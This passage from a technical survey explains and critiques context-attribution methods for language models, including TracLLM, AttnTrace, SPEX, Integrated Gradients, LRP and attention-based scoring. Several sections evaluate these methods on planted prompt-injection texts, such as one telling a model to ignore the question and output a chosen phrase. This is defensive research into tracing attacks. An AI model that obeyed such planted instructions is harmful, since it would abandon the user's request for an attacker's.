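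Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the assumption that few sentences usually matter by counting those whose removal changed the answer's probability by at least a factor of two. They found only a handful, even in long texts. However, they removed one sentence at a time, so the count misses facts that a document states twice. The assumption is therefore least well supported for repetitive documents.

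Repetition also weakens the fit. Suppose a passage appears five times and any one copy is enough to produce the answer. If random masks hide each copy half the time, the answer disappears only when all five are hidden, which happens in one mask out of 32. A run of 500 masks would then include only about 16 with the evidence fully removed.

ContextCite scores show which parts of the context led to the answer, and these may differ from the parts that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, that sentence should score highly even though it doesn't support the answer. The scores are useful for finding the cause of an error, but a high score shouldn't be presented to readers as an ordinary citation.

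Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-scored sentences and by computing the linear datamodeling score. For the second test, the tester draws new random masks, adds up the scores of the sentences left visible in each, and computes the rank correlation between these totals and the answer's actual probabilities. This is a fair check of whether the scores predict the effects of random deletions, but it somewhat favours ContextCite, which fits its scores to the same kind of mask.

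### Choosing the next mask from earlier results

ContextCite draws all its masks without using any results, so even if the first 20 runs suggest that a sentence is irrelevant, the remaining masks test it just as often. CAMAB, the method in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), uses earlier results to choose later masks. It keeps an estimate of each sentence's score and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it draws one plausible set of scores, shows the model only the sentences whose drawn scores are positive, and updates its estimates from the result. CAMAB therefore includes sentences with uncertain scores in some rounds but not others, and usually includes those that seem helpful.

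CAMAB needed up to 30% fewer model runs for similar quality. On 200 HotpotQA questions, each with at most 40 sentences or other segments of context, its top choice after 40 runs was a human-marked supporting fact 78% of the time, compared with 68% for SHAP. SHAP largely caught up in the deletion tests after 60 runs, and the two methods performed almost equally on news summaries throughout. CAMAB also beat ContextCite, but they used different versions of the output, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing masks adaptively.

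Pan, Murugesan and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle too early on a poor answer. They recommend the method when computation is limited and expect SHAP or ContextCite to do better when it is plentiful. Repeated evidence probably makes settling too early more likely, because once both copies of a fact look helpful, most masks will include both and few will show what happens when either is missing.

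### Halving the document

TracLLM, the method that Wang and colleagues developed for long documents, doesn't score every passage. It takes a number K, the number of passages to return, and searches as follows:

1. Split the document in half repeatedly until there are more than K groups.
2. Score each group as if it were a single source unit, for example by permutation sampling.
3. Keep the K highest-scored groups and discard the rest.
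4. Split each remaining group in half and return to step 2. Stop when every remaining group is a single scored passage.

The earlier two-step lease example can be extended to eight passages, with the rule about the building permit in passage 3 and the permit's expiry date in passage 6. The probability of "30 June" is again 0.92 when both passages are visible and 0.10 otherwise. With K = 2 and exact Shapley values, the search takes two rounds.

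| Round | Scores | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | passages 1–2: 0; passages 3–4: 0.41; passages 5–6: 0.41; passages 7–8: 0 | 3–4 and 5–6 |
| 2 | passage 3: 0.41; passage 4: 0; passage 5: 0; passage 6: 0.41 | 3 and 6 |

The search finds the right passages but scores four groups twice, so it uses as many passes per shuffle as scoring all eight passages directly. It saves passes only on longer documents. Each round scores at most 2K groups, and each group takes one pass per shuffle. With e shuffles, a round takes at most 2Ke passes. Because the groups halve in size each time, a document with n passages needs about log₂(n/K) rounds. The total is therefore proportional to

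$$K \cdot e \cdot \log n \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad e \cdot n$$

The table counts the passes for K = 5 and 20 shuffles.

| Passages | Scoring every passage | Search, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 540 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 1,160 |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 1,760 |

The later passes are also shorter, because the model no longer processes the discarded groups. For K = 5, the model processes about 11 full documents' worth of text for one shuffle at every stage of the search, compared with about n/2 documents' worth for shuffling all n passages directly. With 400 passages, the search should therefore be about 18 times faster, and Wang and colleagues measured that ratio on a 40,000-word text. They timed only one example at each length, so the exact match is partly luck.

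### How early pruning loses evidence

The search can't recover a passage after discarding its group. Suppose the lease needs three facts to establish the end date, in passages 1, 3 and 6, but K is still 2. In the first round, three groups each score 0.27, and the search has to discard one of them. No combination of the remaining passages can then produce "30 June", so every score in the second round is zero and the search returns two arbitrary passages.

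A group's score can also hide the effects of the individual passages in it. If passage 3 gives the correct date and passage 4 gives a conflicting date from an older lease, their effects may cancel out. The search would then discard both, even though scoring each passage separately would have shown that passage 3 matters.

Wang and colleagues proved that the search finds all the relevant passages if the model gives the answer only when every relevant passage is visible, or if any one of them is enough. K must be at least the number of relevant passages, and the scores must be exact Shapley values. Every group with a relevant passage then scores above zero and every other group scores zero, so the search always keeps the relevant groups.

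Many ordinary documents don't meet these conditions. A lease that states a two-step fact but gives the permit date twice fits neither situation, because one passage is necessary and the other two are interchangeable. A real model's probabilities also change slightly when irrelevant text is added or removed, so irrelevant groups rarely score exactly zero.

TracLLM therefore modifies ordinary Shapley values by averaging only the largest 20% of the changes each group produces across shuffles. In the two-step lease, a relevant passage raises the probability by 0.82 in half the shuffles and by nothing in the other half, so its score rises from 0.41 to about 0.82. The scores no longer add up to the change in output, and keeping only the largest changes favors those inflated by noise. Still, this way of averaging raised precision on one set of planted texts from 0.78 to 0.90. The full method also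 scores each group by showing it alone and by leaving it out, then takes the highest of the three scores.

When K is too small for the number of repeated passages, the user can delete the first K results and run the search again until the answer changes. Wang and colleagues tried this on documents with ten planted instructions and found 80% of the planted passages in 2.11 runs on average. Repeating the search works for interchangeable copies, but it can't fix a search that discarded a necessary fact.

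### The planted-instruction test

Wang and colleagues ran TracLLM on the same planted-instruction test as the simpler masking methods, using Llama 3.1 8B and 100 documents each from MuSiQue (Wikipedia paragraphs, 11,214 words on average), NarrativeQA (stories, 18,409 words), and QMSum (meeting transcripts, 10,614 words). Each document contained five copies of the malicious instruction, and each method returned five 100-word passages. The table gives precision, the share of those passages that contained planted text, followed by the time per document.

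| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94, 404 s | 0.96, 645 s | 0.98, 359 s |
| Each passage alone | 0.94, 4.2 s | 0.95, 5.4 s | 0.98, 4.0 s |
| LIME/ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72, 411 s | 0.78, 648 s | 0.90, 362 s |
| Permutation sampling, 5 shuffles | 0.68, 456 s | 0.71, 1,043 s | 0.79, 418 s |
| Asking the model for its sources | 0.22, 2.2 s | 0.25, 3.4 s | 0.21, 3.0 s |
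| Leave-one-out | 0.17, 192 s | 0.21, 464 s | 0.19, 182 s |
| Gradient | 0.06, 8.8 s | 0.05, 10.8 s | 0.08, 6.6 s |

TracLLM's recall on MuSiQue was 0.77, lower than its precision but close to the maximum possible. Some inserted instructions crossed a boundary between passages, so each document had about six planted passages, but TracLLM could select only five.

Scoring each passage alone matched TracLLM's precision on MuSiQue in about a hundredth of the time. Each planted passage could produce the wrong answer by itself, so a more elaborate method had no advantage in precision.

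Wang and colleagues also tested an even simpler method, which ranks passages by how similar their meaning is to the model's answer, as judged by a separate text-embedding model. This method never reruns the model being explained, yet its precision on MuSiQue was 0.72, the same as LIME/ContextCite. The planted instructions contained the wrong answer word for word, which makes them much easier to find than evidence in most real documents.

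TracLLM's search mainly saves time. With 20 shuffles instead of 5, permutation sampling was about as precise as TracLLM, scoring 0.95 on MuSiQue, 0.93 on NarrativeQA and 0.98 on QMSum, but it took roughly five to seven times as long (1,876, 4,280 and 1,703 seconds, respectively). TracLLM is still slow, taking six to eleven minutes per answer on a server with four high-end graphics cards. Wang and colleagues suggest using it to investigate attacks and faulty answers afterwards, when a delay matters less.

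When Wang and colleagues searched over sentences instead of 100-word passages on MuSiQue, recall fell from 0.70 to 0.54. But deleting the sentences the search found still cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%. Some of the missed sentences may have been harmless fragments of an instruction, so the search probably got worse by less than the drop in recall suggests.

### When passages work together

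TracLLM's advantage over scoring each passage separately is larger when the evidence isn't repeated. With one planted instruction instead of five, its recall averaged 0.93 across the three collections, compared with 0.84 for separate scoring.

Wang and colleagues also planted two texts that worked only in combination. One said that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea", and the other told the model to ignore the question and output Bob's favourite phrase. Scoring each passage alone found only 14% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%. In a similar test with false statements in retrieved documents, the figures were 36% and 91%.

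This is the best evidence for the method, because it tests something that the alternative, which is a hundred times faster, can't do. The tests used GPT-4o mini because the smaller Llama model was less capable of combining the texts, and they compared the wording of its outputs instead of the probability of its answer. They didn't include permutation sampling or ContextCite, which can also detect joint effects, so they don't show that halving the document improves accuracy.

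A real-world case suggests that TracLLM can also handle natural text. In 2024, Google's AI search summaries recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. When Wang and colleagues ran TracLLM on 303 comments from the original discussion to find the one most responsible for the glue advice, it identified the joke.

### Finding interactions with a sparse Fourier transform

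TracLLM returns passages, but its scores don't indicate whether those passages repeat each other or depend on each other. As the two versions of the lease showed earlier, telling these cases apart requires scores for groups as well as single units. This is difficult because there are so many groups. With 100 source units, there are 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five. Earlier interaction methods score every set up to a chosen size, which limits them to about 20 units in practice.

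Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, extend the reach to about 1,000 units by assuming that only a few sets matter. Take the three-word review "acting never fails", and suppose a classifier gives it a score that is positive for praise and negative for criticism. The word "acting" makes no difference, and the other two words have these effects:

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
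| "never" | −2 |
| "fails" | −2 |
| "never" and "fails" | 2 |

The words "never" and "fails" each have a Shapley value of +1, so both look like praise, even though each counts as criticism when the other is hidden.

A Fourier transform describes the same outputs as a sum of simple patterns, one for each set of words. The pattern for a set equals +1 when an even number of its words are visible and −1 when an odd number are. Each pattern is multiplied by a coefficient, which is the average of output times pattern over all masks:

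$$c_T = 2^{-n}\sum_{S} \chi_T(S)\,f(S)$$

Here c_T is the coefficient for the set of words T, and the sum runs over all 2ⁿ masks. For the mask that leaves the words in S visible, χ_T(S) is the value of T's pattern (+1 or −1) and f(S) is the model's output. In the example, the coefficient is −0.5 for the empty set, −0.5 for "never", −0.5 for "fails" and 1.5 for the pair. The four coefficients involving "acting" are zero. With all three words visible, the patterns multiplied by their coefficients add up to −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, which equals the model's output. The large coefficient for the pair shows that the two words act together.

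A 1,000-word review has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, but still only four would be non-zero if only "never" and "fails" mattered. SPEX finds them by showing or hiding some words together. Suppose it does this with "acting" and "never" in the three-word review. This leaves four masks, but the coefficients for "never, fails" and "acting, fails" merge into one number, 1.5. To separate them, SPEX repeats the four runs with "acting" switched to its opposite state, which changes a coefficient's sign only if its set contains "acting". The number stays at 1.5, so it must belong to "never, fails".

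This used all eight possible masks, so it saved nothing on three words. On a long text, SPEX ties the words at random to eight switches, which gives 256 masks per round. It chooses which words to flip in each round using an error-correcting code, the mathematics that lets a receiver repair a garbled message. As a result, it needs only about 5 × log n rounds to identify sets of up to five words, instead of one round per word. It does all this with three different random tyings, so that coefficients that merge in one can often be separated in another. The total is roughly

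$$3 \times 256 \times 5 \times \log_2 n$$

masks, or about 25,000 for 100 units and 38,000 for 1,000. If many sets have large coefficients, too many of them merge and the method can fail.

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness by predicting the model's output f for 10,000 new random masks:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum(\hat f - f)^2}{\sum(f - \bar f)^2}$$

where f̂ is the prediction and f̄ is the average output. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. On large inputs, SPEX was up to about 20% more faithful than methods that give each unit a single score. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, its most important set of three was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

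Like most of LIME's copies, these randomly masked texts have much of their content masked, so a high R² may be less informative about the effect of deleting one clause from an otherwise intact contract. Kang and colleagues also measured the effect of deleting the most influential units, which is closer to that case. SPEX again beat single-score methods on large inputs.

### Fitted trees instead of coded masks

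Tens of thousands of passes are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by also assuming that important combinations usually contain smaller combinations that matter. They tested this assumption on 20 inputs each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When a set had one of the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the sets made by removing one unit from it did too. "Never fails" fits the assumption because "never" and "fails" each have a non-zero coefficient.

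ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits a series of small decision trees to the outputs, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree for the example could split first on whether "never" is visible and then on whether "fails" is visible. The first split can be found because the average score is −1 when "never" is hidden and 0 when it is visible. If neither word had any effect on average, and only the combination mattered, a tree built one split at a time would gain nothing from splitting on either word first. The method then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients without running the large model again.

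ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness. Butler and colleagues say SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 units, so ProxySPEX would need roughly 2,000. They compared the methods on inputs of 256 to 512 words, 64 to 128 sentences, or 60 to 85 image patches and caption words. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average than LASSO, the sparse linear fit that ContextCite uses. LASSO stopped improving as the number of masks grew, which suggests that it had reached the limit of what one score per unit can express.

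SPEX did poorly with these smaller mask budgets. With 8n log₂ n masks (about 5,300 for 100 units), it found more influential units than LASSO only on the sentiment task. A method that can represent interactions is therefore a poor choice when there are too few masks to estimate them.

Even ProxySPEX takes a long time on long documents. Wang and colleagues' server took 411 seconds to run 500 masks on an average MuSiQue document, which has about 112 passages. At that speed, 2,000 masks would take about 27 minutes and 20,000 about four and a half hours. Butler and colleagues used more masks for longer inputs, at least 2n log₂ n for n units. For 1,000 units that is about 20,000 masks, so the tenfold saving may not hold at the top of SPEX's range.

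## Methods that read the model's internals in one or a few passes

Masking methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they have to rerun the model many times to explain one answer. Someone with the model's weights can instead use the internal values from a single run to score every token, which saves a lot of computation on long inputs. However, most of these scores measure things like sensitivity to tiny changes, which can differ a lot from the effect of removing the text.

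### Why one backward pass is enough

A language model turns each token into an embedding and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Let f be the output to explain, such as the log-probability of "30 June", and let h⁽ˡ⁾ be all the numbers that layer l produces. The backward pass starts at f and applies the chain rule one layer at a time:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial h^{(l-1)}} = \left(\frac{\partial h^{(l)}}{\partial h^{(l-1)}}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial h^{(l)}}$$

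Because f is a single number, each step carries back just one sensitivity for each number in the layer. When the calculation reaches the embeddings, it has the sensitivities for all n tokens. The plain gradient score of token i is then

$$s_i = \sum_k e_{ik}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ik}}$$

where e_ik is the k-th number in the token's embedding. One forward and one backward pass are therefore enough, however many tokens there are. Both passes still take longer on a longer text, but the total time doesn't have the extra factor of n.

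A backward pass uses a lot of memory because it needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. Suppose a model has 32 layers and stores 4,096 two-byte numbers per token after each layer. For 100,000 tokens, these numbers take up 26 gigabytes, and a backward pass normally needs several such sets per layer. Software can save memory by discarding some of the results and recomputing them later, but this takes roughly one more forward pass.

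### Averaging gradients along a path

A gradient describes only tiny changes to the input. If a model is already almost certain of its answer, a tiny change to the deciding word may hardly affect the probability, even though removing the word would destroy the answer. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient at m points between a blank input x′ and the real input x:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k-0.5}{m}(x-x')\right)$$

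Here x_i is one number in an embedding, and a token's score is the sum over all the numbers in its embedding. As m grows, the sum of the scores approaches f(x) − f(x′), the change in the output.

The number of steps needed depends on how suddenly the output changes. Suppose the probability of an answer depends on one word, and let *a* run from 0 (blank) to 1 (the real word). The probability rises gradually in one model, as σ(10*a* − 5), and jumps in another, as σ(100*a* − 50), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

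| Method | Gradual rise | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the real input | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 1 step | 2.50 | 25.00 |
| 5 steps | 0.99 | 5.00 |
| 25 steps | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| 50 steps | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True change | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The plain gradient misses the word in both models. Five steps are enough when the output rises gradually, but give five times the correct value when it jumps. Users can catch this mistake by checking whether the scores add up to the change in output, though errors of opposite sign can cancel.

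Each step takes a forward and a backward pass over the whole text. Judging by how long one gradient took on the long stories in TracLLM's experiments, 50 steps would take about nine minutes, slightly longer than leave-one-out took to score 100-word passages.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) also object in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that the scores depend heavily on the choice of blank input and path. For text, points along the path are also as unnatural as masked inputs, because a point halfway between a blank and "June" is not the embedding of any word.

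### Why gradients become noisy

A deep network's output can follow a smooth trend and still have small, rapid ripples. For example, the function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) rises by about 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and the ripples never move it by more than 0.01. But its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11, so the gradient at a single point is almost useless for predicting what happens when x goes to zero. Depth makes this worse because the chain rule multiplies the layers' derivatives together, and distortions in one layer can grow in the next.

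As with sampled Shapley values, a longer input also makes an irrelevant token more likely to get the highest score. Adding up token scores within a sentence can favour long sentences. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tested a gradient method that adds up the absolute sensitivities of all the tokens in a source unit. For example, if each irrelevant token scores 0.1 and the deciding token scores 1, a five-token sentence with the deciding token gets 1.4, but a 20-token sentence with no evidence gets 2.0.

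On TracLLM's planted instructions, the gradient was barely better than chance. Its precision was 0.06, while random guessing would have a precision of about 0.05, because roughly 6 of 112 passages in the MuSiQue documents contained planted text. The experiment did not vary length alone, and a gradient can also fail on a short text, so the result doesn't show how much of the failure came from long inputs.

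### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but it replaces the ordinary derivatives with rules for sharing out credit. Its designers meant it for the pixels of image classifiers, as *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) notes in adapting it to the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The main requirement is conservation. If R_i⁽ˡ⁾ is the relevance of number i in layer l, then

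$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = f$$

In an ordinary layer, output j is a weighted sum of inputs x_i with weights w_ij. A common rule, called the ε-rule, divides the relevance in proportion to what each input contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}w_{i'j} + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

If two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to an output with relevance 4, they get 3 and 1. If they contribute 6 and −5, they get 24 and −20, because the contributions nearly cancel and the rule divides by their small sum. Adding a constant ε to the denominator makes the shares more stable, but relevance is no longer fully conserved. With ε = 1, the shares fall to 12 and −10, which add up to 2 instead of 4.

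Transformers also contain steps that are not weighted sums, such as activation functions, which transform each number separately and nonlinearly. LRP passes relevance through these functions unchanged, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). SiLU, an activation function in many language models, has a slope of zero when its input is about −1.28, although its output there is −0.28, so the plain gradient loses any contribution that passes through that point, while LRP keeps it.

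In attention steps, the model multiplies a weight by a value, and both depend on the input. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 8, the product is 4. Multiplying each factor by its own gradient assigns a relevance of 4 to the weight and 4 to the value, for a total of 8, which is twice the product. Halving each share brings the total back to 4.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts the rules to attention and normalisation layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) gives its efficient form as the input times a modified gradient,

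$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x f$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and the tilde marks the altered backward rules. The calculation takes one backward pass, so its cost grows with length in the same way as the plain gradient's. The rules do require changes for each type of layer. Early versions for transformers applied them inside the attention blocks and skipped the other main part of each layer, which processes each token separately. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid such gaps by working on the list of operations that standard software records during the forward pass. It adds the information that LRP needs to each operation and then passes relevance back through the list.

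Conservation doesn't make the scores faithful, because giving every token an equal share of f would also conserve the total but explain nothing. LRP's success on the earlier verb-agreement test is better evidence, but that test used smaller networks and texts much shorter than a contract.

### The dispute over attention

Transformers also compute numbers that look like ready-made explanations. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head decides how much information the current token takes from itself and every earlier token. If β_j measures how well token j matches what the current token is looking for, its attention weight is

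$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\beta_j}}{\sum_i e^{\beta_i}}$$

Attention weights are positive and add up to 1. To trace an answer back to the input, someone can average the weights that the answer's tokens give to each input sentence. The model already computes these weights, so the explanation takes almost no extra computation.

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights are poor explanations. They found that the weights correlated weakly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that they could often change the weights a great deal without changing the output much. Serrano and Smith found that attention weights partly predicted the effect of setting a weight to zero, but that gradients predicted it better.

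Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the existence of other weights with the same output doesn't rule out the original weights as an explanation. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help someone who reads the weights to learn what would happen if the text changed. A large weight may also carry little information. Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a head multiplies each weight by a list of numbers taken from the token, so a weight of 0.6 on a full stop contributes almost nothing if those numbers are close to zero.

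Pramanik and colleagues later measured the effects directly by replacing a token's internal contributions with those from another run and recording how far the answer's log-probability fell. On 512-token inputs to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, the rank correlation with these falls was 0.49 for attention rollout, which follows attention through successive layers, and 0.41 for the gradient. Attention did somewhat better than the gradient, unlike in Serrano and Smith's experiments, which used different interventions. Both correlations are too low to trust either method's ranking of single tokens.

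### Learning which heads to trust

Simply averaging attention across heads treats them all alike, but most are irrelevant to any given answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show this with a report of an American football game and a question about the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head gave high weights to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals, while two others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated words. Across a larger set of tasks, average attention performed quite poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, one of the two models they tested on given texts.

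Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. If A_lh(i) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to source unit i, averaged over the answer's tokens, then

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,A_{lh}(i)$$

To fit the coefficients θ, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and deleted a random half of each text 32 separate times. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted the resulting changes in the answer's probability. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. ContextCite can use 32 passes per explanation, so AT2 starts to save computation after about 2,000 explanations.

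Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass per answer. In tests that deleted the highest-scored tokens or sentences, it consistently beat the gradient and average attention, and did about as well as running separate masking experiments on every text. Coefficients learned from a general collection worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. These results are good evidence that attention contains usable information about what a model relied on, although the tests used deletions and AT2 was itself trained on random deletions.

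Long texts add a storage problem. For a model with 1,024 attention heads (32 layers of 32), storing all the attention weights for a 100,000-token text takes about 20 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Tracing a 100-token answer requires only the weights from those 100 tokens, which take about 20 gigabytes, or 0.2 gigabytes when averaged over the answer. AT2 can recompute the weights it needs when the software hasn't stored them.

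Some methods read only a few attention heads. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) uses a single head in the Vicuna language model, whose attention is concentrated on the words that contain the answer. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) works on documents that mix text and images. It uses 90 labelled examples to select heads, then reads those heads in one forward pass.

The selection compares each head's attention to the evidence before and after replacing that evidence with material from another document. *MULTATTNATTRIB* calls this a causal test, but it measures only the change in attention, and a head's attention could change sharply without influencing what the model writes.

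On 608 questions about documents averaging about 4,500 words and 13 images, the method still found evidence more accurately than asking the same model to cite its sources. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.60 for text, compared with 0.49 for citation, and 0.78 for images, compared with 0.62. It took 2.2 seconds per question instead of 15.7 and used about 15 gigabytes less memory. A result counts as correct if it points to the passage or image the question was based on. The test therefore measures whether the method finds supporting evidence, which may not be what the model used to answer.

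### When repeated evidence shares the attention

Choosing good heads doesn't solve the problem of repetition. Because a head's weights add up to 1, several copies of the same fact have to share them. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), from the group that developed TracLLM, derive a limit for m relevant tokens:

$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1+(m-1)e^{-c}}$$

Here c grows with the differences between the tokens' internal representations. If the representations are identical, c is zero and no token can get more than 1/m of the attention, so with five copies each gets at most 20%. If they are very different, the limit is close to 1 and has little practical use. Wang and colleagues also checked the effect by adding malicious passages while keeping the total length constant, and found that the highest attention weight on a malicious token fell steadily.

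AttnTrace changes attention averaging in two ways. It scores a passage by only its K most-attended tokens, because attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the rest add mostly noise. It also repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages and averages the results, so that copies of the same fact compete for attention less often. The number of subsets is fixed in advance, so the number of forward passes doesn't rise with n.

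On HotpotQA questions, each with 50 retrieved passages, AttnTrace found malicious passages with precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM. It took about 10 seconds per answer, while TracLLM took more than 100. AT2 performed worse than AttnTrace in these experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest that repeated evidence weakened its scores and that the most useful heads may differ between tasks. This conflicts with AT2's good results after general training, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues didn't test it on repeated attacks.

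Using subsets of the passages helps when a fact is repeated, but it can hurt when the answer depends on two facts together. If each subset contains 40% of the passages, both facts appear in only about 16% of subsets. AttnTrace supplies the finished answer, so it can still measure the attention to either fact when the other is missing, but the model might not have given that answer from that subset.

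AttnTrace's scores also depend on how often a passage happens to be sampled, because the method divides a passage's total by the number of all subsets, including those without the passage. With 30 subsets, each containing 40% of the passages, a passage appears 12 times on average, but the count typically varies by about 2.7. A passage that appears 15 times scores 25% higher than it would with 12 appearances of the same strength. Dividing by the number of appearances would remove this source of error.

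Attention tracing also requires access to the model's internals. For private models such as GPT-5, Wang and colleagues suggest reading the attention of an open model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, as it processes the same text and answer. This may find an attack that works on both models, but it is much weaker as an explanation of GPT-5's answer, because the scores come from a different network.

### Adding curvature, then cutting the text into windows

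HETA combines attention with curvature and masking. For token i it calculates

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

M_i is the token's share of the signal that attention carries to the answer, accounting for the size of what each head passes on. S_i estimates curvature, or how fast the gradient changes. I_i measures how much the model's predictions change when the token is masked. The numbers β and γ set the balance, and both are normally 0.5.

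The curvature term is meant to catch words that the gradient misses, but Pramanik and colleagues' own example suggests that it often won't be enough. Their function, log(1 + eᶻ), is nearly flat when z is very negative. Moving z from −6 to 0 raises it by 0.69, while the gradient at −6 predicts a rise of only 0.015. Adding the curvature raises the prediction to 0.059, still less than a tenth of the real change, because the curvature at −6 is also nearly zero. The masking term is more likely to find words that the gradient misses in this way.

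Masking and curvature also require the extra computation that the other methods avoid. The full table of curvatures for 2,048 tokens with 4,096 numbers each would have about 70 trillion entries. HETA estimates the parts it needs with random vectors, but it does so for each token and masks each token in turn, so the computation is again multiplied by n.

To reduce this work, Pramanik and colleagues split long inputs into windows of 512 tokens, each overlapping the next by half. They also tried a simplified (low-rank) estimate of the curvature and a version that uses only some of the layers. The table gives their results for 2,048-token inputs, with AOPC as the deletion score.

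| Version | Deletion score | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.58 | 1,230 |
| Windows | 0.54 | 690 |
| Windows, simplified curvature | 0.55 | 580 |
| Windows, some layers | 0.52 | 525 |

Windows cut the time by 44% and the deletion score by only 7%. The relative savings are plausible, but the absolute times are hard to believe. They work out to about 1.2 seconds per example. Even at its theoretical top speed, the same kind of graphics card could run fewer than 20 full forward passes of GPT-J in that time, while the published procedure masks each of the 2,048 tokens separately. Pramanik and colleagues also report the same time, 455 seconds, for full HETA on 512-token and 1,024-token inputs. The runs may have used a shortcut that the paper doesn't describe.

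A small average loss can hide a complete failure on some documents. Tokens no more than 256 apart always share a window, but tokens 512 or more apart never do. If the two-step lease has its rule about the building permit on page 2 and the permit's expiry date on page 40, no window contains both facts, so masking either one changes little. Repetition has the opposite effect and makes text look too important. If both pages state the end date, each copy looks essential in its own window, even though removing either one from the full lease would barely matter.

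HETA also rescales M within each window so that it adds up to 1. A window of irrelevant text therefore gets the same total for this term as the window with the answer, and the other two terms have to distinguish them. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that windows can miss long-distance interactions but describe these as rare. Such interactions may be more common in contracts, which have definitions on one page and exceptions on another, than in the stories and short biographies they tested.

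### Internal features

Scoring words doesn't show what the model detected in them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each of a model's internal vectors as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features match something a person can name, such as legal language or a wrong answer to a number puzzle.

Most sparse autoencoders work on one token at a time, so their output grows with the text. With 128 active features per token, a 26,920-token document produces about 3.4 million feature readings. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the internal vectors over a whole stretch of text before looking for features:

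$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}x_t$$

where T is the set of tokens in the stretch and x_t is the vector for token t. The result is about 128 features, however long the stretch is. They trained the autoencoder on single turns of chat conversations with Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, and then applied it to documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens. These were about 150 times as long as the average training example.

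For a 30,023-token paper on drawing realistic grass, the averaged features included computer graphics and machine-learning research. The usual per-token features, summed over the paper, included neither. For a 26,920-token financial document, only the averaged features included macroeconomics. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because Der and colleagues chose these two documents by hand from about 50. Their larger comparisons used ordinary chat turns.

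Averaging also removes the details that often decide an answer. A 30-token clause in a 30,000-token contract makes up 0.1% of the average, so a feature strongly active only in that clause will probably not be among the 128 features the method keeps. Even on chat turns, a language model given the averaged features picked the right text from ten candidates only 74% of the time, compared with 95% when given the strongest per-token features.

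### From description to cause

A feature may be active because of a document's subject without affecting the model's answer. When a model reads a long lease, a "property law" feature is probably active throughout, whichever sentence led the model to answer "30 June". To find out whether the feature affected the answer, someone has to change the feature and see whether the answer changes.

Attribution graphs estimate such effects without testing each feature separately. Each node is an active feature, and each connection is a gradient-based estimate of how strongly one feature affects another or the output. With L layers and k active features per layer, a per-token graph for N tokens has N × L × k feature nodes, while a graph that averages within each of T stretches of text has at most T × L × k. For a 30,000-token document, four layers and 128 features, the per-token graph has about 15 million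 nodes, and a graph that averages the whole document as one stretch has at most 512. People needed hours to understand Anthropic's earlier circuits for prompts of only tens of words, so nobody could read a graph with 15 million nodes.

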